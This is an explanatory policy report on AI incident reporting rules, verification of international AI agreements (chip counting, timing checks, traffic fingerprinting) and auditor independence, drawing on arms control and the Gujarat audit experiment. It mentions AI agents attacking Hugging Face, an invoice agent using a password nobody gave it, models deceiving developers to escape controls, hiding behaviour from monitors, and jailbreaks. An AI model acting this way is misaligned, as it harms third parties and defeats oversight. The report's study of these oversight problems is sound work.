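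Reporting deadlines usually start when the developer discovers the incident. A limit of 72 hours from discovery would have brought the notice to Australia forward by at least a week, but it would have made little difference in Philadelphia, where almost all of the delay came before Anthropic knew. Such a deadline can even reward developers for not searching their logs, because they don't have to report incidents they haven't discovered. It works better alongside a duty to monitor.

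Evidence can also be lost when notice comes late. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* points out that organisations typically keep their logs for 90 days. An organisation that learned of a break-in after 84 days would have six days left to save them. The writer co-founded a security company, so he has a commercial interest, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on that. He counts about 30 accounts of unauthorised actions that four developers disclosed between July and October, and believes the true number is over 80. About half of the cases affected someone outside the company.

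OpenAI has promised to alert organisations in Singapore as soon as it is confident that an incident has occurred, but it has not committed to a specific number of days. Lehane said that some governments want a thorough analysis and others want to know at once. Wei and Heim describe how a developer could do both by sending a short notice soon after discovery and adding the analysis later. In *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) proposes a 24-hour limit for the first notice.

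### Which incidents count

SB 53 requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must report it to an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Most kinds of incident qualify only if they have already caused harm. Loss of control of a model, or theft of or tampering with its weights, counts only if it kills or injures someone. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, which means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, from one event. The only kind that doesn't require harm is a model deceiving its developer to escape its controls, and it counts only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

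Officials understandably thought the law didn't apply to the attack on Hugging Face, since nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. The invoice agent case would also fall far short of the law's thresholds. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and creates a state office to enforce it. Its final text closely follows California's, so the shorter deadline will apply to a similarly small set of events.

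The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The code of practice sets deadlines of two to fifteen days, with the shortest for major disruption of critical infrastructure. The EU's definition of a serious incident is broader than California's and includes deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and violations of fundamental rights. OpenAI did notify the EU about the Hugging Face incident. But the EU rules, like California's, mainly cover harm, so a near miss may never be reported to the AI Office.

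American federal agencies give the widest definition, in non-binding guidance. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation* (2026) defines a control incident as one in which agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits their operator has set, whether or not anyone outside is affected. A near miss falls short of this but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. The invoice agent's use of the old password would be a control incident, and a login that a clerk blocked would probably be a near miss.

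The word "uninstructed" excludes some harmful cases from the definition of a control incident. If a criminal had hidden text in an email telling the invoice agent to use the password, the agencies would count the login as instructed and not as a control incident, even though the supplier's orders would be just as wrong. Investigators may need weeks to find out whether the agent was instructed, so a company that reports only control incidents might wait until it knows.

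The agencies recommend ten practices, from limiting an agent's access to telling the public. Developers should keep logs that agents can't alter, have people check the important facts, and replay the incident to confirm that new controls would have caught it. They should notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including those it only passed through to reach another target. After meeting their legal duties, they should voluntarily send reports of incidents and near misses to the federal testing centre and the National Security Agency (NSA). If an incident happens during training, the developer should also make sure the fix doesn't teach the model to hide its behaviour better.

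Ortega tries to define incidents without listing harms in advance. Before releasing a system, a developer would explain in writing why it doesn't threaten national security, and any event that weakened a claim in that argument would count as an incident. If the developer had claimed that its agents never use credentials nobody gave them, a single use of such a password would count. This partly avoids Collingridge's problem, because lawmakers don't have to foresee each failure. But it depends on developers making specific claims, and they would have a reason to keep them vague. The proposal also covers systems only after public release, so it would have missed agents that escaped from a test.

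Laws for frontier developers leave out many AI systems. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) object that the RAISE Act defines what it covers by the money and computing power spent on training. A smaller model may be dangerous if someone gives it tools and lets it act alone. In June, University of Toronto researchers showed that models anyone can download could run a computer worm that changes its approach as it spreads. The developer of such a model has little to report because it can't see what people do with their copies.

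Matias and Zhang want reporting duties to extend to the businesses that build and run agents, with more attention to how independently an agent acts, what tools it has and where people use it. This would cover thousands of companies with no safety staff. The American system for reporting pesticide poisonings is somewhat encouraging, because farm workers, doctors, poison centres and laboratories all contribute. Their reports go to a network of local, state and national agencies, which pass the more important cases upwards. But agent incidents may be harder to report, because a doctor can often recognise pesticide poisoning, while a hospital clerk may not know that an agent changed an order, let alone which model was involved.

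### Candid reports and lawsuits

A useful incident report explains what failed, when engineers knew and which safeguards they had neglected. Hoefer notes that a plaintiff or prosecutor would want the same information. The federal practices do not address legal privilege, the rule that keeps some communications between lawyers and clients out of court. A commentary in the National Law Review advises companies to have lawyers direct their incident investigations where appropriate, to preserve privilege. This advice is sensible for a company, but it makes incident sharing harder, as does the secrecy of cyber insurers' lawyers.

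GovAI wants governments to test a safe harbour, meaning legal protection for developers that report early and candidly. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), also suggests protection from liability that arises from taking part in reporting. Evidence from medicine suggests that people respond to such promises. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts couldn't obtain the reports.

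One objection is that protecting developers' reports would hurt victims. The Medicare portal's operator shouldn't lose a claim because OpenAI reported to a regulator first. Under ASRS, the FAA can't use the pilot's report but can still investigate the event with other evidence. A law could make a similar compromise by keeping a developer's report out of court while leaving its logs and the victim's records available. Reporting would then be less risky for the developer, and the victim could still use all the evidence that existed before the report.

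ASRS's other protection, removing names, would be much harder to copy. The United States has hundreds of thousands of pilots, but only a few companies train frontier models. A report that a swarm of agents had attacked a model-sharing website would identify OpenAI to anyone who followed the news. Engineers could stay anonymous more easily than their companies could, and a system open to them wouldn't depend on their employers' consent. But a manager could often guess who had written a report, and the report might include trade secrets.

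It also matters who receives the reports. In October the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, though no federal law clearly required it. Days later it put Emil Michael, an under secretary in the Department of War, in charge of designing a process for reporting to federal officials. Like NASA, the federal testing centre, which will receive voluntary reports under the practices, has no power to punish. A process run by the White House and the military may get faster attention for an emergency, but developers that fear political or commercial consequences are likely to word their reports cautiously.

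### Investigating and spreading the lessons

Current laws do least about the later steps, which are investigating incidents and applying the lessons across the industry. GovAI notes that the EU doesn't require an independent investigation after an incident, or require developers to share lessons routinely with the rest of the industry. The AI Office can investigate, as it is doing with OpenAI, but mainly to find out whether a company obeyed the law. Ortega would let a government agency study the system involved and then require every relevant developer, not just the one that reported, to make the improvements the agency recommended. If the agency identified the cause correctly, one company's failure would lead to new requirements for its competitors within months.

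CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends an independent investigation board alongside mandatory, voluntary and public reporting, so that each kind of report makes up for gaps in the others. It also warns that data from separate schemes can be impossible to combine. American cybersecurity reporting is already fragmented, with at least 45 requirements from 22 federal agencies. AI reporting could become fragmented too, since California, New York, the EU and the White House have already written or begun their own rules.

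Anyone can already contribute to several public databases. The best known is the AI Incident Database, which publishes reports of harm after editors have checked them. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, gathers news reports automatically. These collections show what kinds of failure people are noticing, and compiling them doesn't require a developer's permission. But their operators can't demand logs, and Wei and Heim found that the databases often lack the information needed to learn from an incident. The invoice case would enter them only if the supplier or a journalist reported it. Industry has its own exchange through the Frontier Model Forum, but any details stay among its members.

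On 28 October 2026, at an online meeting with leaders from 22 countries and the European Commission, Singapore's Prime Minister Lawrence Wong proposed an AI incident reporting pilot for interested countries and other parties. The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety* reports that participants would first agree on categories of incident and what information to share, then work out how to collect and exchange it securely. Wong cited aviation as the model. He also pointed out that information about frontier models now comes from their developers, although governments and businesses that use the models also see failures and near misses.

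A pilot could begin without a treaty, and participants could correct poorly chosen incident categories before many countries depended on them. But it would have less to build on than some older international systems did. The International Atomic Energy Agency generally admits a country to its incident reporting system only if the country already has a national one. Few countries have a national system for AI incidents, so the first participants may have to decide what counts as an incident domestically while negotiating a shared definition with other countries.

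## How rivals verify each other's promises

Countries that share incident reports, as Singapore has proposed, mostly have to take one another's word for what happened. Allies may accept that, but governments that suspect each other of seeking a military advantage won't. If the United States and China promised to limit or test their most capable AI systems, each would want a good chance of catching the other cheating.

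### What makes a promise checkable

Suppose two rival countries agree not to train any AI model above a certain size without testing it together. To check compliance, each country needs to observe something that would look different if the other cheated, such as the number of chips running in a data centre. Each country's inspectors need to get close enough to see it, and the host needs a way to let them in without revealing military plans or a company's model weights. When the evidence is unclear, both countries have to accept someone's judgement of what it means.

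How good the inspectors must be depends on what a cheat stands to gain. Let p be the probability that they catch a violation in time, G the gain from cheating undetected and L the loss to a country they catch. On average, cheating doesn't pay if

p × L > (1 − p) × G

If a government would gain as much from undetected cheating as it would lose from being caught, inspectors need to catch more than half of all violations to deter it. If the gain is nine times the loss, they need to catch more than 90%. A government that believes an advanced model will decide its next war would expect a very large gain from cheating, so it might cheat under inspections that would deter it if less were at stake.

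Inspectors usually have to look more closely to catch more violations, but the countries they inspect have reason to resist. Inspectors who see enough to confirm that a country is keeping its promise may also see enough to help their own side attack it. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that this trade-off is the main obstacle to arms control. They find it in the arms races between the world wars, in the Cold War and in Iraq after 1991.

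### Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began work in 1957. At first its inspectors checked only particular reactors and materials, often because the country that supplied them had insisted. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, required members without nuclear weapons to accept checks on all their nuclear material, and the agency began signing agreements with them for these checks in the early 1970s. The basic method is bookkeeping, in which a plant declares how much uranium or plutonium it receives, holds and ships, and inspectors weigh and sample the material to check those figures. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and aims to notice within about a month if that much separated plutonium goes missing.

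Checking a country's records of its nuclear material can't reveal material it never declared. Iraq belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in the 1980s IAEA inspectors visited its Tuwaitha research centre about twice a year. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors with much wider powers discovered a large secret nuclear weapons programme. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, in buildings that earlier inspectors had no right to enter. In 1997 the agency adopted the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit undeclared places at short notice and take swabs that can reveal tiny traces of nuclear material. Each country decides whether to accept the protocol, and more than 140 have.

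Finding a violation doesn't necessarily end it. In 1992, samples taken by the International Atomic Energy Agency showed that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. North Korea refused further access, left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't oblige the five nuclear powers it recognises to accept the checks it requires of other members, so Washington and Moscow negotiated separate agreements to inspect each other. Inspections under the last of these, New START, stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. New START expired in February 2026.

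The Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in April 1997 with its own inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Many ingredients of chemical weapons also go into pesticides, inks and plastics, which makes the inspectors' job harder. Negotiators therefore listed the chemicals and set quantities above which a plant must declare them. Chemical companies helped work out inspection rules that protected trade secrets, so a host may cover sensitive equipment if it can show another way that it is complying.

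By July 2023 inspectors had confirmed the destruction of all the stockpiles that members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes, but undeclared weapons remained a problem. In September 2017 the convention's organisation confirmed that Russia had destroyed everything it had declared. The following March someone tried to kill a former Russian spy in England with a Soviet-designed nerve agent that Russia had never declared. Any member can demand a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site in another member's territory, but none ever has.

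The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975 and has no inspectorate. The Soviet Union joined it and then ran an enormous secret weapons programme, which the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk briefly exposed. Members began negotiating a protocol that would add inspections in 1995. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that visits would endanger the secrets of its biodefence laboratories and drug companies without catching cheats. The talks collapsed that year. The convention's permanent support office has about four staff.

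These treaties differ partly for technical reasons. A plant that enriches uranium needs unusual equipment and leaves distinctive particles behind. A biologist can grow a large culture from a single vial, using tanks that also make vaccines, and sterilise the tanks before an inspector arrives. More generally, Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) that arms control is hardest when a technology's civilian and military uses look alike, and when the technology is so widespread that inspectors would see many unrelated secrets.

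Politics matters too, since chemistry also looks civilian and still has an inspectorate. Inspectors can also find a biological weapons programme. United Nations inspectors in Iraq learned that in 1988 the country had imported about 39 tonnes of material for growing bacteria, while its hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year. Iraq admitted in 1995 that it had made biological weapons agents. The inspectors could keep demanding an explanation because Iraq had lost a war and the Security Council had imposed inspections on it.

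Biology has advanced for fifty years since the Biological Weapons Convention came into force, but the convention still has no inspectorate. At the start of that period, nobody had sequenced the complete DNA of any organism. By 2002 scientists could build poliovirus from DNA ordered by mail. These advances made it easier for inspectors to identify a microbe, but they also let smaller laboratories do dangerous work. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN that his administration would pioneer an AI system to verify compliance with the convention. Such a system could compare shipping records and laboratory reports faster than people can, but governments would still have to agree to provide them.

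### What inspectors could see of AI

An AI model is a file, and anyone who has it can copy it onto a disk. Training a leading model, however, takes thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make. The chips usually sit in large data centres that use a lot of electricity and show up in satellite images.

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) therefore considers agreements based on a compute threshold, a quantity of computing power above which a violation becomes possible. The number of chips needed to cross such a threshold is

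N = C / (s × T)

where C is the number of calculations in the training run, s is how many each chip completes per second and T is the time in seconds. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. An Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, might complete about 4 × 10¹⁴ per second in practice. A 90-day run would take about 32,000 of these chips and roughly 45 megawatts, enough for more than 30,000 American homes.

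A 90-day training run would be hard to hide, but a patient cheat could spread it over a year and use about 8,000 chips. Better training methods would also make cheating easier. If they cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third of the previous year's level each year, the 90-day run would need only about 3,600 chips after two years. A fixed threshold would therefore allow more capable models over time.

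Inspectors would first have to find the chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates several ways to do this.

| Method | Maturity | How invasive it is |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors visit and check the chips | Established | Invasive |
| Video inspection of the data centre | Relatively established | Relatively invasive, but only during set-up |
| Live video tour directed by an auditor | Relatively established | Relatively invasive |
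| Timing how fast a chip answers trusted servers | Novel | Not invasive |

The timing method works because a signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip answers within four milliseconds, it is at most 400 kilometres away, since the signal has to travel there and back. The owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its answer, but can't make it seem nearer. This assumes that nobody has copied the secret key the chip uses to identify itself, since another machine could then answer in its place.

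An inspector can know where a chip is without knowing what it is doing. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) discusses software that would classify each chip's work as permitted or forbidden. A developer might disguise forbidden work, much as people word requests to get around a chatbot's safeguards. The software would also miss work on unmonitored chips. Running a finished model takes relatively few chips, so inspectors could be confident about such work only if they monitored virtually every relevant cluster.

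Training records are another possible source of evidence. If an agreement limited the use of AI-written training data, inspectors could search the data for such text. But they would need proof that the developer had shown them the data it really used, and according to the paper, the methods for proving this are not yet ready to implement.

Rivals may also distrust the monitoring equipment, since whoever built it could have hidden a way to control it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes checking the traffic on the link between a data centre and the outside world, without a processor that both sides have to trust. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from the data, and it changes if anyone alters the data. Fingerprints could help show that a data centre's owner had declared all of the centre's traffic. The proposal doesn't address whether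 the declared work was allowed.

If no monitoring is good enough, countries could switch off their chips and let a rival's inspectors confirm that they are off. *The Closing Window* (2026) treats this as a last resort because the chips' owners would lose all the income from running models on them.

Readiness varies a lot between these methods. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes physical inspection as "currently deployable", although it takes a lot of labour and can't monitor continuously. The same paper cites Miles Brundage and colleagues' four-level scheme for AI audits. The highest level adds short-notice visits, destructive testing of sample chips and constant monitoring for deception. Brundage's group judged the highest levels "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

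These ratings describe the techniques more than the time it would take to build an inspection system. Chemists could test a sample for nerve agent long before the chemical treaty took effect in 1997, after more than a decade of negotiation and another four years of waiting. A country that wanted to inspect AI data centres next year could use existing techniques, but it would need the other side's permission and enough trained inspectors.

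Even inspectors who knew everything about a developer's chips couldn't check many of its promises. The developer of the hospital's invoice agent could have switched off its monitor without noticeably changing the number of chips or their power use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) therefore aims to verify that model evaluations are authentic, as well as to locate chips and confirm that known chips aren't doing a large training run. Otherwise, a developer could have a cautious model tested and use a different one. Inspectors could guard against this by comparing a fingerprint of the tested weights with one taken from the model in use.

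Someone also has to decide whether an alarm indicates a real violation. Suppose, for illustration, that inspectors monitor 200 data centres, one of which is violating an agreement, using a method that catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of compliant sites. On average it will flag about ten compliant sites, so an alarm has only about an 8% chance of being right. No international body now has the job of judging such evidence about AI, and if each country judged the alarms itself, it could dismiss those about its own sites and treat those about its rivals' sites as proof of cheating. Several independent checks would help, because a compliant site is unlikely to fail all of them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes six layers of verification and considers how to handle ambiguous findings.

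Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, want the United States to speed up work on verification technology before it knows whether it will need an agreement. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, they and their colleagues favour measures that cost little if the feared risks turn out to be unlikely. This is a cautious version of the construction claim. It seems sensible for research on tools, which a government can begin alone, but a government can't secure a rival's consent in advance the same way.

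### What governments have agreed

On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a joint statement, "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". According to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), 22 leaders endorsed it, including those of Germany, Canada and Australia, but not those of the United States, China, Britain or France. The Independent Singapore's *Singapore Prime Minister Lawrence Wong* reports that nine more countries signed soon afterwards. The statement calls for mandatory testing before release and asks UN members to consider creating a body that would write standards, enable verification and convene governments whenever an AI system passed an agreed capability threshold.

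The statement is not binding and doesn't say what the thresholds should be, so for now nobody can check much beyond who has signed. At a follow-up meeting on 28 October, Singapore's prime minister suggested that small groups of interested countries develop practical tools rather than start with an "elaborate new international architecture". CNA's *Interested parties, countries can come together to launch AI incident reporting pilot* reports that he wanted participation to remain voluntary. Countries could start such groups quickly, but a country with something to hide could stay out.

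The Paris call of 9 November goes further by including companies. NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı. Güvenlik bildirimi imzalandı* (2026) lists Microsoft and Hugging Face among the signatories, so OpenAI signed alongside the company its agents had attacked. Britain, Japan and the US Treasury secretary took part in the meeting, but none of their three governments was among the six that signed.

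ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that the signatories agreed to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in standard formats and collect them in a public repository. Anyone could then check whether a developer had published results for a new model, but not whether it had withheld the worst ones as "sensitive". Governments also plan secure channels for whistleblowers, who might reveal what a company had omitted. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French presidency's announcement included no timetable or sanctions.

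The Paris signatories want to build on the international network of AI safety institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024, and China was not a founding member. The institutes can check one another's methods through joint testing exercises, but they can't use the network to inspect one another's data centres or demand a model from a foreign developer.

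Even a close ally can lose access to another country's AI models. *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) reports that the Trump administration had blocked American developers from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to models for safety testing, and lifted the block only on 11 October 2026. It also describes an open letter in which scientists from 34 countries call for an international body to oversee containment standards for AI systems capable of cyberattacks and keep a register of serious incidents. Some containment rules would be relatively easy to check, since an inspector can find out whether a test machine has a network connection. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who did not sign, attributes the recent incidents mainly to engineering failures. Containment standards would be useful even if he is right, because they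 are meant to prevent that kind of failure.

The United States and China have the most to gain from checking each other's promises but have agreed on the least detail. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that their leaders' September summit in Washington ended without a formal AI agreement but produced plans for a channel to report AI incidents. The two governments also agreed to hold regular talks, which the White House calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik.

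A useful channel needs a shared idea of what to report, and experts in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* already differ on that. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks an agent's unauthorised access to websites in either country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. An attack like the one on Hugging Face would fit Triolo's description but probably not Chan's.

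Triolo adds that each government would first need a system that makes its own companies report incidents, and the United States still had no federal law that clearly did so. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that by 17 November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

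The channel could still be valuable in an emergency. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, and it has never verified anything, but operators test it constantly so that it will work when leaders need it. The American and Chinese governments could test an AI channel the same way. If either government traced an attack on its networks to the other country, it could check whether the other had sent a warning. But if it had received no warning and detected nothing itself, it couldn't tell whether the other side was hiding an incident or had none to report.

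Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards, Trump announced "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what they would contain or when the two countries would negotiate them. Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. This promise is especially hard to check because a missile launched by a person looks the same from outside as one launched by a computer, and militaries closely guard the records that would show which it was.

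Three days before the summit, Washington tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests that methods for enforcing such restrictions could serve as a trial for the methods a future AI agreement would need. American officials could learn whether the timing method works, but China would first encounter it as a tool for keeping chips away from Chinese companies, which might make it harder to accept as a neutral check later. The method also wouldn't work on chips that lack the necessary features. In the Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, the Treasury secretary says China is ordering few of the Nvidia chips it is still allowed to buy because it is trying to build its own.

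## What makes an institution adequate

Inspectors with every right a treaty or law allows can still miss a serious failure, or find one that is never corrected. Whether an institution detects serious failures and gets them corrected in time depends on six factors: coverage, access, skill and resources, independence, authority to act, and follow-up.

All six matter in the invoice case. An outside checker would have caught the agent only if her job included checking the developer's monitoring (coverage), the developer let her read its logs (access), and she had the time and training to spot one unauthorised login among thousands of ordinary ones (skill and resources). She would also have needed to be able to report it without losing her contract (independence). Then somebody would have had to make the developer switch the monitor back on (authority), and somebody would have had to check later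 whether it was still running (follow-up).

Outside evaluation had a gap in coverage before the attack on Hugging Face. Most of the agents ran on an internal research model, which outside pre-release product tests might never have covered. The quality of the later investigation depended on access to transcripts, and METR's report improved greatly once OpenAI supplied fuller ones.

Time is often the scarcest resource for outside testers. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a blog post by miclchen, lists how long they had with new models. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, had eight days with GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The UK AI Security Institute received Claude Sonnet 4.5 a week before its launch in 2025.

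The British institute's work on GPT-5.5 also shows what happens without authority or follow-up. In six hours its experts found a "universal jailbreak", a method that gets around a model's safeguards on a whole class of requests. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that other outside testers had confirmed this. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the institute couldn't properly test the final version. The institute had no power to delay the release until it had checked the fix.

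### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on independence comes from factories in India. Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required plants that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons to measure pollutants in the plant's air emissions and waste water.

Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but a proper one cost roughly 40,000 for a textile plant, the most common kind, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. This happened under rules that looked strict. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could work for the same plant for only three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report.

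Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to test a different system. Their sample was all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. They assigned 233 plants at random to the new system and left 240 under the old one for comparison. The new system ran for two years and differed in four ways:

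- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, then about $900, whatever the report said.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

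To check how honest the old system was, the researchers also had engineers repeat readings at some of the comparison plants. Auditors had reported 7% of these plants as above the legal limit for particulate air pollution, but the engineers found 59% above it. Auditors had placed 73% of the plants between 75% and 100% of the limit, while the engineers found 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported a plant as within the limit in 29% of their readings.

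The new system cut such false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully at plants that hadn't hired them. So the old system's false reports can't have come only from a few dishonest firms.

Pollution fell too. About six months after the last audits, the average reading at plants in the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The dirtiest plants accounted for nearly all of the drop. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. This pattern is probably because the regulator seldom threatened to close plants that were slightly over the limit, but usually threatened closure or cut off a plant's power when a reading was more than ten times the limit. Duflo and her colleagues tentatively put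 the costs at $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300.

Every plant in the new system got the whole package, so the experiment can't show how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus had an effect of its own. Over a longer period, auditors might have learned to collude with the engineers who checked them.

### How far the result carries over to AI

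Auditors are tempted to please their clients wherever the clients choose and pay them, so that part of the result should apply to AI. Duflo and colleagues wrote that in every market they knew of, the audited party hires its auditor directly.

The remedy is harder to apply to AI evaluation. The engineers could repeat a reading at the same outlet with the same instruments, but an AI agent may behave differently in a second test, and evaluators still disagree about what some tests measure. A second team could at least read the same stored transcripts and report what the first team missed.

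Gujarat also had dozens of audit firms, while only a handful of organisations can examine a frontier model in depth, so random assignment would have few to choose from. Learning how a frontier developer works takes months. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors to complicated clients for longer than a year.

The biggest difference is what happens after a bad report. Gujarat's regulator could close a plant, and the plants that cleaned up were the ones most at risk of closure. An honest report on an AI developer may embarrass the company, but in most places no official has to act on it.

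### Credit ratings and the Boeing 737 MAX

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that packaged mortgages into bonds chose and paid the agencies that rated the bonds. A bank could show a planned bond to several agencies and pay only those whose ratings it used. Many investors could buy only highly rated bonds, so a top rating was valuable to the bank. The official Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011) reported that Moody's gave its top rating to about 30 mortgage-related securities every working day in 2006 and later downgraded 83% of those securities.

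Bad forecasts of house prices caused some of those errors, and an honest agency with the same forecasts would have made them too. But there is evidence that how agencies were paid also mattered. Duflo and her colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies had more business at stake. In 2008 New York's attorney general got the main agencies to agree to charge up front, so that a bank could no longer get an unwelcome rating for free, though banks still chose which agencies to hire.

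The FAA let Boeing's own employees do much of the checking on the 737 MAX. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that the FAA eventually delegated 79 of the 91 plans for showing that the aircraft met safety rules. In a 2016 survey by Boeing, 39% of the employees who did this work said they had perceived undue pressure.

Boeing had added software called MCAS, which pushed the aircraft's nose down if a single sensor showed the nose was too high. During development, Boeing made the software much more powerful, but key FAA officials didn't know about the change. MCAS contributed to crashes in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, which together killed 346 people.

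The FAA had the legal authority to ground the Boeing 737 MAX. After the first crash, its own analysts estimated that without a fix, the aircraft could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. The FAA warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The second crash came less than five months after the first, and the FAA grounded the aircraft only after most other countries had. An AI law that lets an official stop a release could fail the same way if the official depends on the developer to explain how serious a fault is.

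### Evaluators inside Anthropic

On 15 October, about a month after Dario Amodei and Sam Altman promised to admit embedded evaluators, Anthropic announced its first team of them. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk-assessment staff. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models.

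Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can object to them publicly as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted a lot of control over what outside reviewers could publish, so these terms may partly result from hard bargaining.

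Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that METR staff who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work. Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators stationing examiners inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. A bank's examiners work for a public authority and the bank can't send them away, while METR is there by invitation.

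Another doubt is whether the team is large enough. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," says Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and wants the team to grow as the models become more capable.

Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker terms. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the company's August risk report and needs approval to publish. Anthropic will pay the consultancy Accenture directly for its evaluations, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't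 have other significant business with the developers they assess. Accenture is big enough to survive losing Anthropic as a client, but the joint business's managers may not welcome a harsh report.

### Evaluators inside OpenAI

OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether safeguards would detect it. METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success at tasks. Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality of the company's alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

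The assessors will see much more than outsiders usually do, including unreleased models and training data. METR can set its own priorities within the training run it is studying. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also sets out protocols for dispute resolution, conflict-of-interest disclosure and cooling-off periods.

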